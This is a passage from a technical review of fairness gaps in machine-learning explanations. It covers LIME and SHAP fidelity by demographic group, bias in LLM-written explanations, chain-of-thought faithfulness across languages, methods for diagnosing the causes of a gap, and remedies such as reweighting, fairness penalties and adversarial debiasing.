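Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 with the attributes withheld had no significant gaps between groups. An organisation that has to use such letters should probably start with one of these. But most groups had around 50 people, so the study could easily miss a gap of 20 points. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and GPT-4o mini from July 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. The researchers also used only one prompt and didn't ask any applicants whether the letters helped them.

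### Explanations of a language model's own answers

Language models also explain decisions and answers without SHAP output to copy from. There is no simple record of the true reasons to check these explanations against, and most studies have measured their style instead.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* gave five models a description of a person and a decision, such as a rejected job application, and asked them to justify the decision. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in cues to the person's group, mostly the name. All eight measures showed highly significant differences, but this means very little because the test, like that of Balagopalan and colleagues, used absolute differences, which chance variation also produces. Comparing two names from the same group would have shown how much variation to expect when the group stays the same.

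The signed differences are more informative. On average, explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and gave about one more reason. Explanations for Muslims gave about 1.5 fewer reasons than those for Christians. Explanations for racial minorities were nearly the same length as those for white people. Four of the 25 signed differences were statistically significant, apparently without correction for multiple tests, and about one would be expected by chance. The religious comparison rests on only eight different prompts. The models didn't make the decisions they were explaining, so the study can't show whether anyone got a less faithful explanation.

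*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) found that the level of explanation models chose for students differed by race, gender, disability and income. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 100 Indian and 100 American student profiles. Students with low incomes, disabilities or less prestigious colleges generally got simpler explanations of the same science and maths problems. Differences by caste and race were mostly not significant. Single attributes often had modest effects. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote at a grade level of 11.1 for Indian students with high incomes and 10.7 for those with low incomes. The gap reached 2.55 grades between the most and least privileged combinations of attributes.

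The objection to the simpler explanations is that the models lowered the level without any evidence about the student's ability. Simpler explanations aren't necessarily worse, and some students will prefer them. Gupta and colleagues measured the level with readability formulas, which don't take account of whether an explanation is correct. They print two explanations of one problem about an alternating-current circuit, with a grade level of 18.7 for the privileged student and 8.4 for the other. Both make the same mistake, calculating the voltage across the capacitor by subtracting 100 volts from 200. The correct voltage is about 173.

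There is more direct evidence that language models serve speakers of African American English worse. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite standard English questions in that dialect, then gave both versions to seven models. On the dialect versions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in the social sciences and from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities. All seven models' answers also varied more across ten repeats of the same question. An explanation of a wrong answer is of little use, and one that changes from run to run is hard to rely on.

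Rewriting the questions in dialect could account for part of the 12 to 14 point drops, but probably not all. When the researchers converted the dialect questions back to standard English, 93.7% kept their meaning, and some of the others may have become harder or impossible to answer. Explanations for the dialect questions were also easier to read. This difference nearly doubled for GPT-3.5 when the model explained its answer afterward instead of reasoning first, but barely changed for GPT-4. All seven models are now old, so the test would be worth repeating on current ones.

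### Whether stated reasoning is less faithful for some groups

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People may read it as an explanation, but the answer doesn't always depend on it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether this reasoning is less faithful for women than for men, or for one race than for another. Such a test would need several runs per person because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a model can give different answers and explanations to an identical input. A single pair of prompts therefore can't separate the effect of a name from ordinary variation.

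The nearest evidence compares languages, which are closely linked to national origin and ethnicity but aren't protected attributes. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked four models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. They altered the models' reasoning, for example by replacing one word with its opposite, and checked whether the model became less confident in its original answer. If it didn't, the answer probably hadn't depended on that part of the reasoning.

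On questions that mainly test knowledge, changing a word affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a West African language with little text to train on. By this measure, the reasoning was more faithful in the language that the models handled less well. Resck and colleagues suggest that a model can often recall the answer in English without using its written reasoning, but more often has to rely on that reasoning in Yoruba. They found no such trend on questions that mainly test mathematical or logical reasoning, where a model can't recall the answer in any language. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found stronger reliance outside English on maths problems, according to their summary, so the two studies don't fully agree.

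This doesn't mean that Yoruba speakers get better explanations, because the models produced valid reasoning and a valid answer for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of the English ones. They were also less accurate in Yoruba. Mistakes in the reasoning also carry over to an answer that depends on it. Among knowledge questions with valid answers in both languages, the altered word changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9.

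The small number of valid Yoruba answers also makes the result less certain. When Resck and colleagues kept only combinations of model, subject and language with at least 30 valid answers, reliance still rose for knowledge questions in languages with less training text, but half as steeply. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was no longer significant. All four models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may recall more in every language.

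## Finding the cause of a gap

In one simulation, LIME's explanations of a neural network had a fidelity gap of 27.63 percentage points between two groups. When the network had each person's group as an input, the gap was 5.92 points. With a logistic regression in place of the network, it was 0.04 points. The data, the model and the explanation method produced the gap together, so an auditor who looks for a single cause will often not find one. It is more useful to change one factor at a time and measure how the gap changes.

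| Step | What to vary | Result that implicates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Data | Group shares, ranges of values and available features in the training data | The gap changes although the type of model, the explanation method and the measure stay the same |
| 2. Black box | Type of model; whether it sees the protected attribute | The gap changes although the training data stay the same |
| 3. Explanation method | Type of surrogate, width of the neighbourhood, number of altered copies, number of features | The gap changes although the black box stays the same |
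| 4. Measure | Scoring rule, cut-off, separate scores for approvals and refusals | The gap changes although the explanations stay the same |

The steps follow the order from data to model to explanation to score. A bank that bought its model and can't retrain it has to begin at step 3. Step 4 needs no new explanations, so it is easy to run at any time. Each comparison should use the same test cases and several random seeds, because a fall in the gap from 5 points to 4 may be noise.

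### The data

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, ran the simulation. They generated 20,000 people with a protected attribute $A$ (0 for the disadvantaged group, 1 for the advantaged) and two features, $C$ and $L$. $C$ is random and unrelated to the group, while $L$ depends on both:

$$L = \text{noise} + 0.7A + 0.3C$$

The outcome $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.9 if $0.5C - 1.5L + 0.5$ is at least zero, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The causal graph has arrows from $A$ and $C$ to $L$, and from $C$ and $L$ to $Y$, so the group $A$ affects the outcome only through $L$. If $L$ were debt, women and men would owe different amounts on average, but the same debt would carry the same risk. A second graph adds an arrow from $A$ to the link between $L$ and $Y$, so the same debt carries a different risk for each group.

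They trained a logistic regression and a four-layer neural network on 70% of the people and used LIME to explain the predictions for the rest, with 1,000 altered copies per person. They repeated this with five random seeds and introduced four problems separately:

- **Sample imbalance:** the disadvantaged group makes up as little as 5% of the training data.
- **Covariate shift:** the training data lack disadvantaged people with low values of $L$, and in the worst case cover only 20% of the range in the test data.
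- **Concept shift:** $L$ affects the outcome differently in the two groups.
- **Omitted variable:** the model doesn't see $C$, although $C$ affects the outcome directly.

The table gives the gap between the groups, in percentage points, at the worst setting of each problem. "With" and "without" refer to the protected attribute in the first three rows and to $C$ in the last row.

| Problem | Regression, with | Regression, without | Network, with | Network, without |
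| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample imbalance | 0.52 | 0.23 | 1.60 | 0.19 |
| Covariate shift | 2.2 | 0.05 | 4.46 | 0.84 |
| Concept shift | 0.55 | 0.04 | 5.92 | 27.63 |
| Omitted variable | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.55 |

The paper's summary rounds the omitted-variable gap to 1.6 and gives 4.52 for covariate shift, while the detailed results give 4.46. For sample imbalance, the paper prints gaps of 0.52 for the network with the attribute and 1.60 for the regression. These two values are probably swapped, because the paper reports that both gaps dropped once the groups were equal in size, to 1.1 for the network and 0.21 for the regression, and a gap of 0.52 can't drop to 1.1.

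The smallest gaps in the table are indistinguishable from zero. With about 3,000 test cases per group and 99% fidelity in both, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.2 points in a single run.

A group's small size did not by itself worsen its explanations. Without the attribute, the network's gap was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or half of the training data. Popoola and Sheppard write in their survey that under-representation makes local linear approximations more variable, but LIME fits its surrogate to artificial copies of the input and makes the same number for everyone. Scarce data can still worsen a small group's explanations indirectly, by making the black box more erratic for that group.

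Balagopalan and colleagues used real data to test the effect of group size. They repeated records from the smaller groups until the black box's training data contained equal numbers from each group. LIME's accuracy gap for the neural network fell from 20.6 to 19.1 points on Adult and from 12.2 to 6.7 on LSAC, but rose from 2.4 to 4.6 on the recidivism data. Unequal group size therefore explains very little of the large gap on Adult. But repeating records adds no new information about the smaller group, so we can't tell from this test what would happen with more data on that group.

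Balancing the groups in the training data does not guarantee equally good explanations. Dhaini and colleagues still found gaps after training language models from scratch on balanced text. A mistake that does not depend on group membership can also affect mostly one group if the feature value that triggers it is more common there, as Van den Bulck and colleagues found.

### Group information in the features

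If men and women had exactly the same distribution of features, there could be no true gap, because the surrogate would agree with the black box at the same average rate for both sexes. Balagopalan and colleagues use a version of this argument. They also trained a model to predict each person's group from the other features. Its AUROC was significantly above 0.5 on all four datasets, including among people with the same outcome.

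So every dataset had the conditions that could produce a gap, including the recidivism data, where the gaps were tiny. The test can't show that group information caused any particular gap.

Removing information about the protected attribute is more revealing. Balagopalan and colleagues kept only features that had no measurable statistical link with the attribute and retrained everything. This failed on LSAC because the models then predicted the same outcome for everybody, so the gaps were zero only because there were no differences in predictions to explain.

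On MIMIC they kept ten of the 49 variables. These barely predicted a patient's sex (an AUROC of 0.54), yet the black boxes still predicted death with an AUROC above 0.7. Accuracy gaps for the additive models and trees fell from between 0.5 and 2.2 points with all the variables to between 0 and 0.6 with the ten. The trees still had AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points.

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that less group information leads to smaller gaps. That may be right, but the new black boxes also had fewer inputs, and a model with ten inputs is usually easier to imitate than one with 49. They also predicted death for only about 3% of patients, compared with 8% for the original network, and a surrogate that always predicts survival would agree with them about 97% of the time. The experiment lacked a control model trained on ten variables that do reveal sex. If that model's gaps also shrank,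 group information would not be the reason.

### The black box and the protected attribute

Leaving out the protected attribute widened the neural network's gap in the simulation when the outcome depended on it, and narrowed that gap when it didn't. The logistic regression's gap was smaller without the attribute in both cases. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) states the condition that separates these cases:

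$$Y \perp A \mid X$$

This condition means that once the features $X$ are known, the group gives no further information about the outcome. The 2025 paper uses "covariate shift" for groups that meet this condition but differ in their features, whereas Mhasawade and colleagues use the term for training data that don't match the test data.

The condition fails under concept shift. In the simulation, the weight on $L$ is always +0.5 for the advantaged group. For the disadvantaged group, it is +0.5 at the "low" setting, which therefore has no shift, −0.5 at the moderate setting and −1.5 at the high setting. A network that takes group membership as an input can learn a separate rule with a straight boundary for each group, and LIME can approximate a straight boundary fairly well.

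A network that isn't given the group can still infer it from $L - 0.3C$, which averages 0 in one group and 0.7 in the other. The network can then apply a different rule to each inferred group, so its decision boundary bends sharply where the inferred group changes. Some of LIME's altered copies fall beyond the bend, where the other group's rule applies, and the fitted line is a compromise between the two rules. The equations make this mechanism likely, but nobody has tested it directly. Mhasawade and colleagues say only that leaving out the attribute may mask its importance.

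The logistic regression can't use different rules for the two groups, so LIME's explanations match it almost perfectly. This isn't a reason to prefer the regression, which is a poor model because it applies a single weight to two groups that need opposite weights.

Under covariate shift the condition holds, and the attribute can only mislead the model. A model trained without the attribute learns about low values of $L$ from the advantaged group, and what it learns also applies to the disadvantaged group. If the attribute is included, the model can treat the disadvantaged group separately, and it must then extrapolate to low values of $L$ because it has no training examples from that group there. The network's gap was 4.46 points with the attribute and 0.84 without it. When the training data covered the full range of $L$, the gap was 0.18 points either way.

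A bank can check the condition by training two test models to predict repayment, one with sex and one without, and comparing them on new people. If including sex improves the predictions, the condition fails. However, the bank has repayment data only for people it approved.

The fairness of the black box's decisions is a less reliable clue. Balagopalan and colleagues noticed that fidelity gaps were largest on Adult and LSAC, where the black boxes were least fair. But their recidivism models had a demographic parity gap of about 22 points, larger than on Adult, with fidelity gaps of at most 2.4. (They also debiased two black boxes, which is a remedy as much as a test.)

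### The simulation against real data

Mhasawade and colleagues repeated their tests on the Adult dataset, and the neural network's results mostly did not match the simulation. A logistic regression indicated that the link between weekly hours and income differs between the sexes. They accepted this difference at a significance level of 0.1, which is lenient for 48,842 people. If the simulation is a good guide, the neural network's gap should widen when its inputs exclude sex, and also when they exclude nationality, which the researchers assume affects income directly. The regression's gap should narrow or stay about the same.

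| Gap between the sexes, in points | With the variable | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, logistic regression | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Sex, neural network | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Nationality, logistic regression | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Nationality, neural network | 8.3 | 7.0 |

All four gaps narrowed, including the network's two, which should have widened. Even so, the abstract and parts of the discussion describe the findings on Adult as consistent with the simulation. The text also gives the gaps between the sexes for the networks as 2.2 to 2.7 points, but the tables show that these are the gaps from average.

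One possible reason is that Adult records each person's family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife". A model can infer much about sex from these values, so deleting the sex column removes much less information than it did in the simulation. Incomes are also harder to predict for men, with accuracy about 13 or 14 points lower than for women. In the simulation, the two groups were about equally easy to predict.

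The test of covariate shift gave mixed results. Mhasawade and colleagues removed men with long working hours from the training data. As they put these men back, the gap for the network without sex as an input fell from 4.61 to 2.94 points, as expected, but the gap for the network with sex as an input rose from 0.50 to 2.93 points.

The size of the gap also differs between studies. For LIME and a neural network that doesn't see sex, Balagopalan and colleagues found a gap of 20.6 points on Adult, while Mhasawade and colleagues found 6.7. Balancing the sexes can't explain the difference, because Balagopalan and colleagues still found 19.1 points with balanced training data. The studies also used different networks, features and numbers of altered copies (5,000 and 1,000). The simulation is therefore useful for choosing what to vary, though it's a poor guide to which way a neural network's gap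 will move on a new dataset.

### The explanation method and its settings

Balagopalan and colleagues list three reasons a surrogate may fit badly: it is a simpler model than the black box, it learns from different data, or it uses fewer features. An auditor can test each one without changing the black box, by using a more complex surrogate, training it on more of the same data, or adding features.

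A linear surrogate can easily fit a curved black box worse for one group than for another. Suppose a bank's model gives a man and a woman the same score of 0.48, just below the cut-off of 0.50. The man's score falls linearly, by 0.02 for each extra thousand of debt. The woman's score also falls as debt rises, but it levels off. To keep the arithmetic short, let LIME use only three equally weighted copies of each person.

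| | Debt 10,000 lower | Actual debt | Debt 10,000 higher | Surrogate's score at actual debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Woman | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

A straight line fitted to three evenly spaced points equals their average score at the middle point. For the woman, that average is 0.55, so the surrogate approves her although the bank refuses her. If other women's scores curve in the same way, the surrogate makes the same error for every woman whose true score is between about 0.43 and 0.50. If women's scores are spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.70, the error affects one woman in six, so fidelity is 83% for women and 100% for men.

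With copies only 5,000 away, the woman's three scores are about 0.61, 0.48 and 0.41. The surrogate scores her just under 0.50, which agrees with the bank, and fidelity for women rises to 96%. Halving the distance cuts the error to a quarter. A gap that shrinks this fast as the neighbourhood narrows probably comes from curvature, and a surrogate that allowed for a curve would remove it.

*Green LIME* (2025) recommends a narrow neighbourhood for LIME when the black box is highly non-linear, but adds that researchers still disagree about how to choose the width. In a simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), the width substantially changed the explanations, and smaller widths recovered the black box's true structure more clearly.

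However, narrowing the width helps only up to a point. *s-LIME* (2022) found that a very small width can reduce all of the surrogate's weights to zero, leaving the explanation empty. *GLIME* (2023) points out that LIME's copies often lie far from the case, and giving them low weights can't make up for a lack of close ones. A single width for everyone may therefore be too large for women and about right for men. The auditor should try several widths and report fidelity for each group at each one.

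Balagopalan and colleagues varied a related setting, the sampling variance, which controls how far the copies spread, using values of $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 20. Gaps persisted over much of this range and were small at both ends. At the low end, the copies are nearly identical to the person, so the surrogate usually matches the black box if the black box is stable there. At the high end, the surrogate matches little except the black box's prediction for that person. A bank would therefore gain nothing useful by choosing either extreme because it had the smallest gap.

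They also mention the number of altered copies as a possible influence, but didn't test it by group. Quadrupling the number of copies roughly halves the random error in the fitted surrogate, so a simple test is to raise the number from 1,000 to 4,000 and then 16,000. If the gap keeps shrinking, random sampling was at least part of the cause. If the gap settles at a steady level, it has some other cause, such as curvature, that more copies won't fix.

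### The measure

The AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points that remained on MIMIC may come from the measure. Balagopalan and colleagues attribute them to class imbalance. The test set has about 2,100 patients, and the black box predicted death for about 3% of them, or roughly 63 people. If about 30 of these are women, a surrogate that ranks two of them at the bottom instead of the top loses about 6.7 points of AUROC for women, while its accuracy for women hardly changes.

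They leave the effect of imbalances that differ between groups to future work. Until someone studies it, an auditor should at least count the positive predictions in each group before interpreting an AUROC gap. If a group has only a few dozen, more test cases will help more than a new explanation method.

On Adult the pattern is reversed. LIME's gap for the neural network was 20.6 points in accuracy but only 3.0 in AUROC. LIME ranked men almost as well as it ranked women, but put many more men on the wrong side of the 0.50 cut-off. The auditor should therefore vary the cut-off first, for example by choosing one at which the surrogate predicts a high income as often as the network does, and then measure agreement again, separately for predicted high and low earners. If most of the gap disappeared, the surrogate's scores would need recalibrating, and there would be little reason to replace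 LIME or retrain the network.

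## Reducing a gap

Researchers have tried to reduce gaps by changing the explanation method, the black box, or both. Some gaps shrank, but no remedy worked on every dataset. The most striking improvement occurred when the black box had become nearly useless. Anyone who tries a remedy should measure the gap again afterwards, along with average fidelity and the black box's accuracy.

### Changing the explanation method

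Balagopalan and colleagues combined LIME with Just Train Twice, a general method for improving a model where it does badly. It needs no group labels during training, which suits LIME because the altered copies are artificial and belong to no group. For each person it works like this:

1. Fit LIME's linear surrogate in the usual way.
2. Convert the outputs of the surrogate and the black box into decisions, and find the altered copies on which the decisions differ.
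3. Multiply the weights of those copies by a chosen factor and fit the surrogate again.

In the earlier example, the bank's model scores the woman at 0.48, just below the cut-off of 0.50. Her three equally weighted copies scored 0.78, 0.48 and 0.38, and LIME's line gave her 0.55, which is above the cut-off, although the bank refused her. The middle copy is the only one that the line classifies wrongly. If its weight is multiplied by ten, the new line gives her just under 0.50, matching the bank's refusal. A factor below eight would not correct the mistake.

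Both lines have the same slope, however, falling by 0.20 for each extra 10,000 of debt. A LIME explanation shows the slope, so her fidelity score improves while the explanation she reads stays the same. With less symmetrical copies, the slope would change too, but it wouldn't necessarily describe the model better.

The AUROC gaps for neural networks narrowed on Adult, LSAC and MIMIC but not on the recidivism data. Balagopalan and colleagues report a significant improvement only for Adult, at the lenient 0.1 level, and some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. The method made less difference for logistic regressions because their gaps were already small. Average fidelity did not change significantly. The method adds little computation, since LIME can reuse the black box's outputs for the second fit.

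The charts show only AUROC gaps, so they leave open whether the method helps with LIME's much larger accuracy gap on Adult.

For tree surrogates, Balagopalan and colleagues randomly repeated people from the smaller groups until the surrogate's training data contained equal numbers from each group. They separately tried balancing the black box's training data. Balancing the surrogate's data mostly failed to reduce the gap. It looked promising for the neural network on MIMIC, but the gap widened substantially for the logistic regression on the same patients.

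These opposite results are probably weak evidence about the effect of balancing. The published gaps suggest that the split between the sexes on MIMIC is already about 55 to 45, so balancing hardly changes the training data. The logistic regression also predicts death for only about 4% of patients, and with so few predicted deaths, a slightly different tree can change the AUROC gap a lot.

Balancing can also fail for the more basic reason that it gives the groups equal weight in the average but does not reward equal fidelity between them. Suppose a surrogate with a single cut-off imitates the black box that uses a cut-off of 5 for the majority and 6 for the minority. After balancing, every cut-off from 5 to 6 gives the same average fidelity, so the software may pick 6 and reverse the gap. Balancing can even work against the worst-served group, because that group is often the largest.

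Dai and colleagues (2021) instead add a penalty to LIME's objective:

$$\min_{g \in G}\;\Bigl[\,\sum_{z} w(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \lambda_1\,\Omega(g) + \lambda_2\,\psi\Bigr]$$

The first two terms are LIME's own, $\psi$ is the new penalty, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much complexity and the penalty count. In their test, the penalty was the difference between the demographic parity gaps of the black box and the surrogate:

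$$\psi = \bigl|\,\mathrm{DP}(f) - \mathrm{DP}(g)\,\bigr|$$

They applied this to a three-layer neural network trained on COMPAS, varied the number of altered copies, and plotted the average mismatch between the two parity gaps with and without the penalty. They call the results promising but present the method as a provocation, and they report no fidelity scores.

Ordinary LIME already picks the surrogate with the lowest combined error and complexity, so for a given number of features, adding a penalty can't improve fidelity on the altered copies and may reduce it. A bank that sets $\lambda_2$ very high could therefore get explanations that preserve the model's unfairness and describe individual decisions badly.

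The penalty also doesn't target the fidelity gap, because a surrogate's wrong approvals and wrong refusals within a group can cancel out. In the example with cut-offs of 5 and 6, if both groups have the same distribution of values, any single cut-off approves the same share of each group. The penalty is then equal for every single cut-off and doesn't affect which one is chosen. For cases like this, Dai and colleagues suggest a richer surrogate, such as a shallow decision tree.

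The software needs a group label for every altered copy. The label is available if group membership is one of the model's inputs, but many lenders deliberately leave it out.

### Debiasing the black box

Balagopalan and colleagues also retrained the neural networks for LSAC and MIMIC with adversarial debiasing. A second model, the adversary, is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions and the true outcomes. The first model is trained to predict the outcome while making the group as hard as possible for the adversary to predict.

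They report that the tree surrogate's accuracy gap on LSAC fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But only the original network was trained on data with extra copies of the failing students' records, so the fairer comparison is with an ordinary network trained without the extra copies. The table gives the gaps between racial groups, in points.

| Neural network on LSAC | Tree, accuracy | Tree, AUROC | GAM, accuracy | GAM, AUROC |
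| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, failing students repeated | 7.4 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary, no repetition | 3.9 | 21.7 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Debiased, no repetition | 0.8 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

In the like-for-like comparison, debiasing reduced the tree's accuracy gap by 3.1 points instead of 6.6. It also reduced the AUROC gap by about two thirds, whereas the published comparison makes that gap appear to have grown slightly.

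This success still means little, because the debiased network predicts the true outcome only slightly better than chance. Its AUROC was 62.4%, compared with 82.9% for the original network and 50% for random guessing. It classified 91.8% of students correctly, but predicting a pass for everyone would be correct for about 95%.

Balagopalan and colleagues add that when they brought the network's demographic parity gap close to 1 point, it predicted a pass for over 99% of students. That can't describe the network in the table, which had a parity gap of 9 points. With 95% of students passing, a network that predicted so few failures would be right at least 94% of the time. The stricter network shows the problem more clearly. If a model predicts a pass for 99% of every group, a surrogate that predicts a pass for everyone has 99% fidelity for every group and no fidelity gap, but it can't explain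 any of the model's predictions of failure.

The MIMIC network kept its predictive power, with an AUROC of 78.4% before debiasing and 81.3% after. The accuracy gap fell from 2.2 to 1.0 points for the additive model and from 2.0 to 1.6 for the tree, while the tree's AUROC gap rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Changes this small could easily be due to chance in a test set of about 2,100 patients.

### How fairness training changes explanations

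Retraining a model for fairness also changes what its explanations have to describe. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) compares SHAP feature rankings before and after training with a limit on differences in error rates between Black people and everyone else. It uses data on urinary infections in small children, bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants, and reoffending (COMPAS). The table shows the rank correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

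| Model | Infections, Black | Infections, others | COMPAS, Black | COMPAS, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Neural network | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The infection data have seven features, so a correlation of 0.96 means that two neighbouring features swapped places in the ranking. The neural network's correlation of 0.57 means that its ranking changed substantially. Most rankings for the bleeding data, which have far more patients, changed little.

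Anderson and Visweswaran describe many of these rankings as significantly different, but they use that label when their test doesn't find a significant correlation between the old and new rankings. With only seven features, even a correlation of 0.86 isn't significant at the 0.01 level, so the correlations are a better guide than the labels to how much the rankings changed.

If the model now relies on other features, a faithful explanation has to change, so a new ranking doesn't mean the explanation is worse. But an audit of the old model's explanations no longer applies, and the bank has to repeat the audit for each group because the ranking can change more for one group than for another.

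The infection data provide another example of a gap that narrowed without real benefit. After fairness training, the share of infections the neural network detected fell from 52% to about 1%. Differences in error rates shrank sharply because the model missed nearly every infection in both groups.

Fairness training may also make explanations less faithful. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, on 9,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They added a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes by pushing apart the model's representations of opposite words about warmth and competence. The average differences in predictions between groups barely changed, going from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity.

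With the penalty, SHAP explanations did worse on sufficiency in all five training runs. When only the top 5% of words remained, the predicted probability shifted by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.128 without it. Pairing the same words at random had a similar effect (0.123 to 0.162), so the decline came from this type of penalty rather than its connection with stereotypes.

The results make the measure itself look doubtful. Keeping more of the important words should bring a prediction closer to the original, but for the penalised model the shift grew from 0.160 with 1% of the words to 0.180 with 10%. The scores may partly reflect how the model reacts to a text that is almost entirely blank. Scoring random explanations would help settle this. El Kacemi and colleagues also measured faithfulness only across all cases combined, so their study doesn't show whether the penalty widened or narrowed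 any gap between groups. They cite earlier work by Brandl and colleagues in which other fairness methods barely changed sufficiency on cases from the same court.

### Training with explanations among the goals

Some methods make the explanations part of the black box's training. Zhao and colleagues, for example, use one loss term for fair decisions and another for equal explanation quality. Popoola and Sheppard published an optimiser called FEU (Fairness-Explainability-Utility) together with GESD, their measure of the gap in stability between groups. FEU is an evolutionary search:

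1. Create a population of random settings, each consisting of a learning rate, a number of training rounds and a cut-off for favourable predictions.
2. Train a neural network with each setting, and measure its AUROC, demographic parity gap and GESD.
3. Favour the settings that no other setting beats on all three counts, and combine and alter them to make the next generation.
4. After the last generation, choose the network whose worst weighted shortfall on any goal is smallest. AUROC gets a weight of 0.4 and the two gaps get 0.3 each.

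They compared FEU with adversarial debiasing, reduction (training under a fairness constraint) and reweighing (weighting each training record to offset bias in the data). The table shows GESD, where lower is better. The two school datasets contain results in Portuguese and maths.

| Dataset | FEU | Adversarial | Reduction | Reweighing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
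| School, Portuguese | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| School, maths | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Recidivism | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

FEU tied with reweighing once and lost to it three times, even though reweighing doesn't consider explanations. FEU had the highest AUROC on three of the four datasets, but the smallest demographic parity gap only on German Credit. On the maths data, its parity gap was 0.16, compared with 0.03 or 0.04 for the other methods.

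Reweighing had an advantage because it used a logistic regression, while FEU used a neural network, whose explanations tend to be less stable. On all four datasets, FEU had a lower GESD than adversarial debiasing, which also used a neural network. However, many of these differences are tiny, and Popoola and Sheppard computed the explanations for only 100 people per dataset. On the recidivism data, stability still differed significantly between the groups after FEU (p = 0.002) but not after reweighing (p = 0.27).

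The search also has little control over explanations. If SHAP and LIME explain the predicted probability, as they usually do, the cut-off can't affect their explanations, so only the learning rate and the number of training rounds can. Searching over features or over how smooth the network must be would probably give it more control. But this would add computation to a search that already needs a lot, because every candidate needs its own training and many SHAP and LIME runs.

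*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* pursues a different target. It uses about 20,000 social media posts that people labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, marking the words that justified the label. The groups are those that the posts are about, such as women, Jews or refugees. The training combines three losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{adv}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{rat}}$$

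The first term is the usual classification loss. The second comes from an adversary trained to identify the group from the model's internal representation, while the model is trained to prevent this. The third, rationale regularisation, rewards the model for predicting which words people marked. The researchers then rate how well Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores match the marked words, from 0 to 1, and subtract the worst group's average from the best group's.

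| Training | Gap, Integrated Gradients | Gap, SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification only | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| With human reasons | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| With the adversary | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.030 | 0.020 |

Rationale regularisation, which gives the paper its name, barely narrowed the gap on its own. Most of the reduction came from the adversary, while human reasons mainly raised the average match, from 0.55 to 0.58 for Integrated Gradients.

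The adversary's effect on classification is unclear because the paper's tables show opposite results. In one table, adding the adversary to a model that already learns from human reasons raises the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.732 to 0.739. In another, the same change lowers it from 0.754 to 0.734. The results come from a single random seed, so chance may explain either difference.

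Most importantly, the method doesn't aim at faithfulness. Suppose a classifier flags a post because it contains the word "refugees", while the annotators marked the insult next to it. An unfaithful explanation that highlights the insult then scores better than a faithful one that highlights "refugees". Training on human reasons might teach the model to rely on the insult, which would be a real improvement, but confirming it would require testing faithfulness for each group.

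Most remedies for gaps in the explanations that language models write have changed the prompt. Some leave out protected attributes. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* uses prompts that call for equally detailed and respectful explanations for everyone, but equally detailed explanations can still be false.

### When a gap remains

Switching to another explanation method is often the easiest step and may reduce the gap more than retraining the current one. In the audit by Balagopalan and colleagues, LIME's accuracy gap for the neural network on Adult was at least six times as large as the tree's or the GAM's. The GAM also had the highest average fidelity of the three, with an AUROC of 98.8% against 95.7% for LIME. Part of the difference may come from training, since the GAM and the tree learned from the network's decisions at a cut-off of 0.50 and LIME learned from its probabilities.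 The GAM and the tree are global surrogates, which describe the model's general behaviour, so the bank should check that they give an applicant a usable reason for her own refusal.

If no explanation method is good enough, the bank can train a readable model and compare its accuracy with the black box's for each group. A loss of 1 point overall could mean no loss for 800 men and a loss of 5 points for 200 women. If the losses are acceptable, switching to the readable model removes the fidelity gap.

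Otherwise the bank should tell users about the gap, as Balagopalan and colleagues recommend. An overall fidelity of 91% doesn't help a loan officer reviewing a woman's application. The notice should give each group's fidelity, the margin of error and the number of people tested. It should also explain the measure in plain words, for instance that the explanation contradicts the model for 16 in 100 women and 7 in 100 men.

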